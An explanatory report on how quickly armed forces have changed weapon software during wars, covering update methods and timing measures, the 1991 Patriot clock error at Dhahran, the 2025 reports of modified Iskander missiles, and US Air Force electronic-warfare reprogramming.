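# How fast militaries have changed weapon software during wartime

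## What it means to change a weapon's software, and how to time it

Weapon software is the code and data that govern how a weapon senses, navigates, communicates and engages targets. It includes the program that interprets a missile's radar echoes, the list of enemy radars that a fighter's jammer uses, and the code inside a drone's radio. Armed forces can change it on weapons already in service, much as a phone maker updates phones it has already sold. *Information Assurance Aspects of Rapid Software Reprogramming* (Siil, 2008) makes a similar comparison, likening reprogramming hand-held and vehicle-mounted battlefield equipment to patching a home computer.

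The physicist Altmann (2024) pointed out in *Verification Is Possible* that an armed drone steered by a person and one that picks its own targets may differ only in their control software, and that a force could load the autonomous version soon after an inspection. How quickly a force could make such a switch therefore matters for arms control and military policy. The nearest evidence is how long forces at war have taken to make other software changes. Interpreting that evidence requires care about what changed and when the timing started and ended.

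### Five kinds of change

A change may affect one value or the whole program. The smallest kind is a change to a setting, which is a value or mode the software already offers. For example, the crew of a Phalanx, a US gun that defends ships at close range, can turn on its automatic mode, which changes how the gun behaves without altering any code.

Mission data is the file of known radars and responses that an electronic-warfare system uses. Technicians can replace this file without changing the program. According to Air Force Reserve Command's *F-16 receives in-flight software update during recent flight test*, an F-16 fighter on a test flight received a new file by satellite link from a laboratory hundreds of miles away and loaded it into the processor that runs its countermeasures. The pilot could then identify a threat that the aircraft could not identify before the update.

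Firmware is software stored on the chips of a device such as a drone's flight controller or radio receiver. If a receiver loses its link too easily, its maker can issue new firmware for it without changing anything else on the drone.

The main program connects sensors, navigation and weapons. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert give the example of a drone that switches from reconnaissance to electronic attack when it gets different software.

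A new trained recognition model is usually the software change that takes the most work. The model is a large set of numbers that a computer works out from many example images or signals, and a weapon uses it to tell a tank from a tractor. To change it, engineers have to gather new examples, train it again and measure how often it errs, because nobody can tell from the numbers how the model will behave. Aerospace America reports a similar case, in which the US Air Force sent small increments of code to a U-2 spy plane in flight and said that its onboard algorithms then recognised targets better. The magazine says the U-2 recognises targets by comparing them with a database of known weapons, so the case falls somewhere between a new model and new mission data.

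This ranking is by engineering effort, which is a poor guide to how much a change matters. For example, a latent function is already in a weapon's software but is disabled or unused. Turning it on may take a single setting, but it may change who chooses the targets.

### From noticing a problem to training the crew

Most changes pass through the same stages. Someone notices that a weapon is failing and diagnoses the cause. Engineers write a change and test it, and an authority approves it. Then someone sends it out, installs it on each weapon and trains the crews on what has changed. A change to a setting can go through all these stages in minutes, but a new main program rarely does.

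Processing and approving a software change often takes longer than writing it, the Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, observed in a set of draft metrics. For software closely tied to custom hardware, such as target tracking in a ship's radar, the board wanted engineers to fix a newly found security hole within a week. The typical time for Pentagon software was 1 to 18 months. The board's target for a full regression test, which repeats earlier tests to confirm that a change has broken nothing, was under a week, compared with a typical two years. The board called its targets notional, and its typical values describe the Pentagon of 2018. Still, contributors to Breaking Defense (2025) who had worked with an Atlantic Council commission wrote that releases to major weapon systems had historically taken months, if not years, and set a goal of weekly releases.

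AI tools speed up writing code more than they speed up the review and testing that follow. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 encourages developers to use these tools. However, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and that AI-written code goes through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand.

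Testing is hard to shorten because a correction can break something that used to work, and the fault can spread between weapons that exchange data. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the Pentagon can already field software faster than testers can properly assess it. Simulators help somewhat, but one that nobody has checked against real trials may only produce false confidence. The three engineers add that user training and revised tactics also have to keep pace with the code, and people can easily leave these out when they quote how fast software was changed.

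### Four measures of time

Fix time runs from noticing a problem to having a tested change ready to send. First-unit time starts at the same moment and ends when the change works on the first weapon in the field. Fleet time ends when it works on most of the weapons concerned. The release interval is the time between successive versions of the same software, whatever those versions contain.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose an army has 200 mobile anti-aircraft guns, and their radar software mistakes a new enemy drone for a bird. Crews notice on day 0. Engineers have a tested and approved correction on day 9. A technician drives it to the nearest battery and has one gun working with it on day 12. From the next day, three technicians update one gun each per day, so the 101st gun gets the correction on day 46 and the last on day 79. Throughout, the manufacturer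 issues a new version every seven days, and each later version includes the correction.

The fix time is 9 days, the first-unit time 12, the fleet time 46 and the release interval 7. A spokesman could truthfully quote any of them. "Weekly updates" sounds best, but the release interval is the least useful of the four for judging how current the software is on a given crew's gun.

Official American measures cover part of this process. DAU's *Program Management Metrics and Reporting*, guidance from the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, includes the time between releases. It also includes "lead time for change", which runs from the moment a programmer commits code to its delivery to the customer, so it leaves out the time spent noticing a problem, diagnosing it and writing the new code. None of the listed measures gives the share of a fleet that has the new version. The September instruction,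 *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), tells the services to measure the whole process from funding to operational use. It also warns against comparing team-level figures across teams, which presumably applies to comparisons between armies too.

### Three delivery routes

To deliver software, a force can send a courier with a memory card or cartridge for the crew to load, or a technician who plugs a service laptop into the weapon. It can also use an over-the-air update, which sends new software or data to a weapon or its carrier over a network link.

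Delivery by hand or laptop needs no radio link for an enemy to jam, but it makes fleet time depend on roads and, with laptops, on the number of trained people. In the gun example, three more technicians would cut the fleet time to 29 days, and a data link might bring it close to the first-unit time. Neither would change the fix time of 9 days.

Some of the work on delivery is meant to remove the need for specialists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft* describes a demonstration in which the company Defense Unicorns put software upgrades on an F-22 fighter, using tools made for computers with no internet connection. The company presents this as groundwork for letting pilots and maintainers update the aircraft themselves. The F-16 sortie is firmer evidence than this company's claim about the future, because the update did reach an aircraft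 in flight. But it was a proof-of-concept test on one aircraft, and Air Force Reserve Command wrote only that the method could one day spread across the fleet.

### How an over-the-air update works

Updating a missile launcher's software involves the same basic steps as updating a thermostat's. NTIA's *Voluntary Framework for Enhancing Update Process Security* (2017), a draft by a working group on internet-connected devices, describes them. The manufacturer packages the software and adds a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The manufacturer may also encrypt the package so that anyone who intercepts it cannot study the contents. The receiving device checks the signature, confirms that the package is intact and meant for this device, and passes each part to the right internal processor. Before installing anything, the device prepares, for instance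 by checking that the battery will last and saving a state it can return to. It then installs the new code, verifies the installed copy, and only then runs it.

The signature guards against forgery. A simple checksum catches accidental damage in transmission, but an attacker can alter the software and make the checksum match. In a weapon, a forged update could disable the system or change what it does. An attacker might also resend an old, genuine version that has a known weakness. NTIA's remedy is a version number that can only rise, so the device refuses anything older. This also blocks a legitimate return to the old version when the new one turns out to be faulty, unless the manufacturer takes an extra step to permit it. The Department of War now requires its software to provide for rollback and recovery.

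A valid signature shows where an update came from but not whether it works. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in many countries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) cited that outage when it published guidance on safe releases with two US agencies. The main precaution is staged release. In the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Security Snippets*, the maker's own staff try the software first, followed by a limited group of customers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this limited stage a canary release, during which the maker watches how the version performs before sending it to everyone.

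Each pause to watch the first few weapons lengthens the fleet time, and in war the crews still waiting for the update have to fight with the fault. Sending the update to every weapon at once avoids that delay but exposes them all to any mistake it contains. The Defense Innovation Board wanted fewer than 1% of changes to embedded software to fail after release, but that is a share of changes, so a single bad one could still disable every weapon that had installed it.

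Even a sound update may take a weapon out of use while it installs, which for an air-defence gun means a gap in the cover. If the installation fails halfway and the saved state does not load, the gun may stay out of use until a technician reaches it by road, a trip the data link was meant to make unnecessary.

### The enemy's pace is a separate quantity

Accounts of recent wars often report how soon the enemy found a countermeasure to a new weapon. That time depends on how many wrecks the enemy recovers, how good its engineers are and how much the weapon troubles it, so it does not measure how fast the weapon's owner can change software. The National Academies' *Agility* defines agility as the developing organisation's ability to deliver working software quickly, and to modify finished software when requirements change or when errors and threats come to light. The Defense Innovation Board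 likewise listed how fast the mission environment changes separately from how fast developers deliver functions.

If the enemy in the gun example alters its drone again on day 30, only 55 guns will have the correction by then. The other 145 will have faced the previous version of the drone without ever having the right software for it. The army needed to make the change within 30 days, but it took 46.

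Battlefield results alone also do not show when software changed. A weapon may start hitting its targets again because it has new code, because its crews changed their tactics, because a workshop fitted a better antenna, or because the enemy moved its jammers.

### Terminal guidance and autonomous engagement

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon onto a target in the last part of its flight, usually after a person has chosen the target. In autonomous engagement, a weapon selects and attacks a target without a person choosing it. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target and explodes, had terminal guidance. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, these versions could pursue an already selected target after losing the data link.

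States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American definitions depend much more on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets than on how sophisticated the machine is. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A weapon that uses terminal guidance to reach a selected target is still semi-autonomous under this definition. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

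The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against one tank formation, which scatters in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. Some weapons stay semi-autonomous largely by choice. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Removing that requirement might take only a small software change.

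Under the 2023 directive, a modification that makes a weapon autonomous needs review by three senior officials before formal development and by three before fielding. There are some exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attacks. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets of an approved autonomous weapon can trigger a new review. Before fielding, the reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, so fast updating is a safety requirement as well as a military advantage. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

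These rules may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked what would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing.

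## Patriot in 1991 and Iskander in 2025: one dated change and one inferred

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose batteries each have a radar, a control station and, typically, eight missile launchers. The US Army changed its software repeatedly during the Gulf crisis and war of 1990–91, and one of those changes is unusually easy to date because auditors investigated it. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the way Patriot's computer handled time. The Army had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

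### How the clock error grew

When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next scan. It then processes only the echoes from a limited region around that position, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

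Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form. Its binary digits begin 0.000110011 and repeat forever, as the decimal digits of one third do. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits. The GAO's figures imply that it used about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1, losing roughly 0.000000095 of a second at every tick.

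The loss is only 0.0000000954 seconds per tick, but the clock ticks 36,000 times an hour. After 8 hours, or 288,000 ticks, the total loss is 0.0275 seconds. A missile flying at 2,000 metres per second covers 55 metres in that time.

| Hours since last restart | Tenths counted | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as share of gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
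| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The error figures in seconds and metres come from the GAO. If 55 metres is 20% of the gate, the gate is about 275 metres deep, and a target that should be at its centre drops out once the gate has shifted by half that depth. The Patriot Project Office, the Army team in Huntsville, Alabama, that maintained the software, likewise told the auditors that the system will not track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, and its radar was searching almost 700 metres from the missile's true position, five times the distance at which tracking fails.

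The GAO's text and table are slightly inconsistent about the Scud's speed. The text gives Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. The table implies about 2,000 metres per second. That fits the 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second that *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, gave for the Al-Hussein, Iraq's extended-range Scud. At either speed, the missile was far outside the gate.

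### Five days to release, ten to deliver

| Date in February 1991 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | The Project Office receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours |
| 16 | 5 | The Project Office releases modified software that corrects the error |
| 21 | 10 | The Project Office warns users about "very long run times" |
| 25 | 14 | A Scud kills 28 soldiers at Dhahran |
| 26 | 15 | The modified software arrives at Dhahran |

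The fix took five days from the arrival of the Israeli data. Israeli crews presumably noticed the drift somewhat earlier, so the full time from discovery to fix would be longer by an unknown amount. The correction was part of a new software version that programmers may already have been preparing, and a correction that needed its own release might have taken longer. By September 1991 the office had run an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems, but the GAO does not say how much testing the February version got before release.

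Delivery to Dhahran took ten more days, twice as long as the work in Huntsville. Army officials blamed the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Another site may have received the new version sooner, so the first-unit time was at most 15 days, not counting installation, which required shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours. The fleet time is unknown because the GAO gives no arrival dates for other batteries.

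According to the GAO, the Army finished the correction nine days before the strike. Retellings sometimes date the update to 26 February, which makes it look as if the Army finished a day too late. The GAO's dates are preferable to those in later accounts because its auditors interviewed the people who maintained the software, obtained the documents on the changes and checked the corrected arithmetic themselves.

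### A remedy that needed no new code

Crews could have removed the error without waiting for the corrected software. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Over 100 hours, restarting every 8 hours would have taken a battery 12 to 18 minutes in total, and the gate would never have moved by much more than 20%.

The message of 21 February told users that very long run times could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. It did not define "very long", and the GAO's description of it mentions no instruction to restart. The battery at Dhahran ran continuously from that day or earlier until the attack. Restarting it at any point in the 20 hours before the attack would have kept the Scud inside the gate, although the battery might still have failed to hit it.

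Army officials told the auditors that they had thought more detailed guidance unnecessary because they considered the Israeli experience atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours at a stretch. The Army had designed Patriot for Europe, where a battery would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and watched for Scuds around the clock. Nobody in the office used the Israeli figures to work out when the system would fail, although the calculation is simple. If the gate shifts by 20% in 8 hours, it shifts by 50% in 20 hours.

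The office also had little data of its own on how crews were using the system. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had declined to attach portable ones for fear of causing a shutdown. Israeli commanders did attach them, and their recordings revealed the drift. The fix therefore depended on an ally's willingness to record and share data, and the five-day count could not begin until those recordings reached Huntsville.

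### The other Patriot changes of 1990–91

An earlier change to Patriot's software was faster. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage the Al-Hussein because it was designed for Soviet missiles that flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. According to Davis, the Army and its main contractor, working with intelligence agencies, identified, assessed and incorporated the necessary software changes in less than a week. The first units to deploy to the Gulf that month already had the changes, so delivery added little or no time, and nobody was yet firing at them.

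Supplying new interceptors took months. In August 1990 the Army had only three of the more capable PAC-2 missiles, which had a faster fuse and a warhead that threw larger fragments. A software change could not have provided either improvement. Through emergency production, every unit had some PAC-2s by the first Scud engagement in January 1991, and about 600 were in the region by the end of that month.

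GAO counted six software modifications "during the conflict". They came a little over a month apart on average if that means the whole period from August to February, or about a week apart if it means only the fighting, from mid-January to the end of February. Davis describes two changes made after the Scud engagements began, one to intercept the missiles at a higher altitude and another to reduce false targets. Each modification meant one to two hours of shutdown, so a battery that installed all six would have been out of action for 6 to 12 hours in total.

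These changes cannot be dated from Patriot's results, because the records are so poor that they might not show even a large improvement after a new software release. The project manager said in 1992 that Patriot had succeeded against about 70% of the Scuds it needed to stop, but Davis told Congress that the records did not support this. One source was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which operators had several times reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The other was a draft report by an engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached craters after someone had filled them in. The report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless there was damage on the ground.

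### The reports about Iskander and Kinzhal

The evidence for the best-known Russian case involving Patriot consists almost entirely of results. On 2 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified the Iskander-M, a ground-launched ballistic missile with a range of up to 500 km, and the air-launched Kinzhal. *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (Balachuk, 2025) summarised the article as saying that the missiles now followed a normal path at first, then dived steeply or manoeuvred in ways that confused Patriot interceptors. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had improved over the summer to 37% in August, but fell to 6% in September, although Russia launched fewer missiles that month. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* attributed the figures to Ukrainian Air Force data compiled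 by the London-based Center for Information Resilience.

The evidence that Russia changed the missiles' software is weaker than the evidence that the missiles behaved differently. Firstpost's fuller summary, *How evolving Russian missiles are 'confusing and avoiding' Patriot defences in Ukraine* (2025), attributes the software claim to analysts, who called upgrades likely. One of them, Fabian Hoffmann of the University of Oslo, said engineers can program a steeper final dive into a missile without expensive new hardware, but that describes only what Russia could have done. *Russia upgrades Iskander and Kinzhal missiles to overwhelm Ukraine’s Patriot defense systems*, a version of the same story from the trade site Army Recognition, opens by stating as fact that Russia has updated the guidance software.

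A Western official told the Financial Times that the first sign of the upgrade was the fall in interceptions. The interception percentages therefore cannot independently confirm an upgrade, because they are what led people to suspect one. The official also said that Patriot data showed missiles departing from their earlier behaviour near the end of flight. This is better evidence, since radar records a missile's path whether or not anyone hits it. But a radar track can show only when a missile first flew differently over Ukraine, not when Russian engineers noticed a problem or finished a change, or whether they changed code, a setting or a part.

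The dates also fit poorly with the inferred change. In May 2025, Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, described manoeuvring missiles with radar decoys, according to TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2025), the US Special Inspector General for OAR's report on support for Ukraine from April to June, likewise attributes Patriot's difficulties to missiles that changed trajectory and manoeuvred, but it does not mention software. The interception rate kept climbing until August, which would not be expected if Russia had made the decisive change by May. Russia may have made another change in September, or something else may have caused the fall in the rate.

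Little can be inferred from the result of a single attack. According to the same official report, Ukraine shot down 1 of 7 ballistic missiles (14%) on 28 June and shot down or suppressed 7 of 13 (54%) on 9 July. Nobody has suggested that engineers reprogrammed either side's weapons in those eleven days.

### All or nothing

*Iskander*, a late 2025 analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, tested the story against data covering a longer period, compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk. Its counts for 2025 cover the Iskander-M and, until October, the similar North Korean KN-23.

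| Period in 2025 | Launches | Interceptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to start of summer | 128 | 20 | 15.6% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37.4% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 17.9% |

Interceptions did fall in the autumn by these numbers, but the summer looks like the exception. October was slightly better than the first months of the year, so comparing it with the spring would show no sign of a new Russian missile.

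RUSI's 37.4% and the Financial Times' 37% are different findings. RUSI's figure covers four months, including September. If August was the peak at 37% and September brought only 6%, the four-month rate would have to be below 37%. The two counts must therefore differ in which missiles or which interceptions they include. Sources also conflict on how many missiles Russia fired at once. RUSI describes a summer engagement with 27 missiles of the Iskander type, while *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives 14 as the most that Russia had fired in one day before 16 October.

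RUSI also found that the chance of getting through varied considerably among missiles, which an average does not show. Ukraine intercepted none of the missiles in 36 of the 50 summer attacks (72%), while six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions. If every missile had faced an independent 37.4% chance of interception, about 63% of attacks would have ended with no interception even if each had consisted of a single missile. The average attack had between three and four missiles, so the expected share would be lower still.

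Because results cluster in this way, a few nights can decide a month's interception rate. If Russia fired 50 missiles in a month and Ukraine stopped three, the rate would be 6%. Adding two of the summer engagements that RUSI describes, one in which Ukraine shot down all eight missiles and another in which it shot down 17 of 27, would raise the rate to 33% without any change to any weapon's software.

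The national interception rate also depends on where the missiles were aimed. RUSI says Ukraine has six Patriot batteries, which can protect only a few places, and a missile aimed at a town outside their reach still counts as a failure to intercept. RUSI also says that in the months before its analysis, Russia had increasingly aimed ballistic missiles at training sites around Sumy, Poltava and Kropyvnytskyi. If those areas had less Patriot cover than Kyiv, the national rate would have fallen for that reason alone.

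RUSI made a better comparison by looking only at places known to have a Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. The interception rate fell there too, which suggests that Patriot did lose some effectiveness. In some earlier months almost every Iskander was shot down in these places, but no month of 2025 came close. However, the decline had begun by 2024, when the rate in defended areas dropped to 15% for the year. It looks more like a gradual shift in the contest between Iskander and Patriot, with a brief recovery in mid-2025, than the effect of one software release in September.

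### Trajectory, decoys and salvos

RUSI weighed three explanations for the latest decline without settling on one. The first is that Russia fired Iskanders on a higher and steeper path. A missile that climbs higher meets less drag in the thin air and comes down faster, which leaves defenders less time. The extra speed also lets it turn harder, because the force available for turning depends on dynamic pressure, ½ρv², where ρ is the density of the air and v is the missile's speed. In air of the same density, a missile going twice as fast has four times the force. The higher path shortens the missile's range, which fits the shift to targets within 150 to 200 km of Russian-held territory. Russia reportedly fired an Iskander this way in a 2017 exercise, when the missile reached an altitude of 100 km before hitting a target 140 km away.

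However, the PAC-3 interceptor, which destroys a missile by colliding with it, has worked in demonstrations against longer-range missiles that are much faster on approach than the Iskander. Sharp turns may be harder for the older PAC-2 GEM-T to counter, and Ukraine uses both. But even if a steeper path is the whole explanation, it would hardly amount to new guidance software. RUSI expects it would need minor software changes at most, since most missiles can already fly several kinds of trajectory. Russian crews might simply enter it as a setting before launch. A Russian engineering association had already written in 2019 that the Iskander constantly changes its path, especially as it accelerates and as it approaches the target.

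Better decoys would be more consistent with the talk of a software upgrade. An Iskander can carry six decoys in its base, and Western specialists knew of them by 2022. The PAC-3's own radar is good at distinguishing decoys from warheads. To fool it, a decoy would have to analyse the interceptor's signal very quickly and send back a misleading one, and how well it does this depends largely on its software. The new code would then be in the decoy, not in the missile's guidance, where Army Recognition placed it. RUSI calls the idea plausible but found no concrete evidence for it beyond the allusions to software. Ihnat's remarks in May would also fit TWZ's simpler suggestion that Russia may just have begun loading existing decoys on more of its missiles.

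RUSI found the third explanation, larger and better coordinated salvos, unconvincing. Ukraine had faced mixed attacks since the start of the war, and many of the targets that Iskanders hit had no other missiles coming at them. On some readings of the data, Ukraine did better when Russia fired more Iskanders at once. CSIS also found that the monthly numbers of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles had almost stopped rising and falling together by October 2025, which suggests that launches depended more on factory output than on joint planning. Volume may have mattered in October, when Russia fired 148 ballistic missiles, compared with 33 a year earlier, but it cannot explain September, when launches fell.

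A shortage of interceptors is another possible explanation. The same Financial Times article mentioned slower American deliveries, and a battery with few missiles left may have to let some targets through.

### What had become public by late 2026

Ukraine shares data on its Patriot engagements with the Pentagon and the manufacturers, who use it to update the system. Officials told the Financial Times in 2025 that these updates often lagged behind Russia's changes, but did not say by how much. In July 2026 Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer of the Ukrainian Air Force, told the Ukrainian magazine Focus that Patriot had been upgraded many times during the war (Купновицька, 2026, *Росія отримала сигнатури Patriot*). He said that the newest interceptor in Ukrainian use, the PAC-3 MSE, had changed substantially as part of Ukraine's adaptation to Russian missiles. His is the most specific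 account of a Patriot response, but it gives no dates and does not separate code from hardware, so it provides none of the four measures of time. The experts in the same article still disagreed about whether the Iskander's manoeuvres and decoys were new or had been there from the start.

One response is plainly hardware, a new interceptor called the PAC-3 Edge. Militarnyi's *Hypersonic Missile Interceptors for Patriot* (2026) reports that the US Army signed a $660 million agreement with Lockheed Martin in October 2026 to support its development.

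Interception rates from 2026 are an even poorer guide to software than those from 2025, because Ukraine was running out of interceptors. Special Inspector General for OAR's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026) reports that from April to June Ukraine kept intercepting drones and cruise missiles at high rates but faced significant shortages of interceptors for ballistic missiles. The war with Iran had used up many of these interceptors. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) estimated that the American stock of Patriot missiles had fallen by at least 65%, though the Pentagon said its arsenal remained deep. Russia fired 126 ballistic missiles in July, the most in any month of the year to that point, according to New York Times reporting cited by EUISS, the European Union's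 security research institute.

The missiles and the tactics were also changing. Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had begun using a longer-range Iskander (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles*), so a count of "Iskanders" in late 2026 no longer covers the same weapon as one from 2025. In October Ihnat said that combat experience had led Ukraine to use its Patriots differently, according to *ЗСУ змінили тактику застосування Patriot* (2026), from Ukraine's national news agency, Укрінформ.

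On the night of 27 August 2026, Ukraine shot down seven Iskander-M or KN-23 missiles, which Militarnyi's *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (2026) treated as a recovery. A few days earlier, President Zelensky had announced the arrival of a few more Patriot missiles. That delivery could explain the recovery, but on a chart it would look just like the effect of a successful Patriot software update.

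## Electronic-warfare data on combat aircraft

The Patriot correction of 1991 changed the system's main program. On combat aircraft, the US Air Force often changes only the mission data, the file of known radars and the responses to them. Specialist squadrons do this work. The Air Force publishes goals for how long a change should take, but it rarely publishes how long the squadrons actually take.

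### How an aircraft recognises a radar

A radar warning receiver detects signals from radars that may be tracking the aircraft. It measures features of each signal, such as its frequency and the time between pulses, and looks for a matching entry in the mission data file. The entry names the radar and, on some systems, sets the response. Luke Air Force Base's *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024), an instruction for a training wing in Arizona, lists the F-16 systems that technicians can reprogram: receivers that display enemy radars to the pilot, and dispensers that release chaff and flares to decoy missiles. A jamming pod also uses stored data to choose which signal to send back.

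Suppose the file lists a hypothetical missile-guidance radar whose pulses come 400 to 420 microseconds apart. If the radar's crew switches to a mode with pulses 300 microseconds apart, the receiver finds no match, and the pilot gets a warning about an unknown signal or no warning at all. Engineers could widen the entry to cover 290 to 420 microseconds. But if airliners carry a weather radar in the same band with pulses 350 microseconds apart, the receiver would report a missile battery whenever an airliner flew by. Someone therefore has to check each new entry against the others.

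That check requires data on friendly and civilian transmitters as well as hostile ones. The U.S. Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a 2021 manual reissued with extra rules for a fighter wing at Osan in South Korea, labels the data red for adversaries, grey for other foreign forces, blue for American systems and white for commercial ones.

F-35 pilots patrolling near Russia encountered a radar that their jets did not recognise, according to TWZ's *Electronic Warfare Systems On Ukraine’s F-16s Getting Specially Tuned To Russian Threats*. Craig Andrle, who commanded their wing, said intelligence had reported a Russian SA-20 air-defence system in the area, but the jet did not identify it as one. He thought the SA-20's crew might have been using a war reserve mode, which a force keeps hidden in peacetime. The F-35 flagged the signal, and ground staff updated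 the data and reloaded it onto the jet. NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system. TWZ does not report how long the update took.

### From a strange signal to a loaded aircraft

The process starts when someone detects a change in radar signals. Intelligence agencies collect the signals, and an Air Force squadron runs computer models that flag any that differ from the records. Aircrew can also start the process by reporting after a mission that their equipment handled a signal badly. The reprogramming centre, which maintains the file, may ask intelligence analysts to confirm that the enemy radar has changed, but it begins work without waiting for the answer.

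Engineers then work out how much the change matters for each electronic-warfare system. They and the commands that operate the aircraft can decide to do nothing, change tactics, rewrite data or code, or alter or replace hardware. The centre sends units a "system impact message" that describes the problem and suggests what crews can do in the meantime. Patriot crews in 1991 needed similar advice, namely to restart the system every few hours.

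If new data is needed, the centre writes it and tests it in a laboratory and, where necessary, in flight. It posts the file on a secret network, with loading instructions and a message explaining what will happen if a unit does or does not install the change. A higher headquarters then sends an "implementation message", which permits units to load the file but does not order them to. At Luke, technicians may put the file on their loading laptops early, but they may not reprogram an aircraft until the message has arrived and the operations group commander has approved.

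This process is code-named PACER WARE when the change is real and SERENE BYTE when it is an exercise. The exercises test whether messages get through and whether a wing can load new software. According to Luke Air Force Base, messages can be a few hours apart in an exercise and several months apart in a routine PACER WARE. A fast SERENE BYTE is therefore weak evidence about how soon aircraft receive ordinary updates.

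Every message carries one of three priorities.

| Priority | Occasion | Time standard |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Combat; the centre works around the clock | The centre releases the change within 24 hours of validation |
| Urgent | Crises; the change takes precedence over other work in normal hours | Flying units receive the change within 72 hours of validation |
| Routine | Day-to-day operations | Headquarters sets a deadline; at Osan, all affected aircraft have the change within 120 days of the centre's message |

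These are goals and standards, and the Air Force lets commands and centres negotiate the urgent goal when a change is complex. The 24 and 72 hours start once someone has validated that a change is necessary, so they exclude the time spent noticing and diagnosing the problem. The emergency goal also ends when the change is released, before technicians load it onto any aircraft. Osan's 120 days is the closest figure to the time needed to update a fleet, but it covers a single wing and starts only after the centre has worked out its solution.

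The Air Force collects figures that would show how well it meets these standards. Luke's technicians must report the first successfully reprogrammed aircraft immediately, then list every reprogrammed aircraft by tail number and completion time. Combined with the date when someone first noticed the threat, these records would show how long the wing took to reprogram its first aircraft and its whole fleet. However, the completed checklists may be secret, which probably explains why the public record consists mostly of goals.

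### The three-hour goal

The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, based at Eglin in Florida, has handled most of the Air Force's reprogramming since 2021. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) reported that the wing's commander at the time, Colonel Joshua Koslov, said the service had updated F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers quarterly, which he considered too slow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, his successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, described the older cycle as annual or semi-annual. The two may have had different aircraft in mind. Both described the interval between releases, not the time needed to make a fix. If a correction is finished at a random point in a quarterly cycle and goes out only with the next release, it waits six and a half weeks on average.

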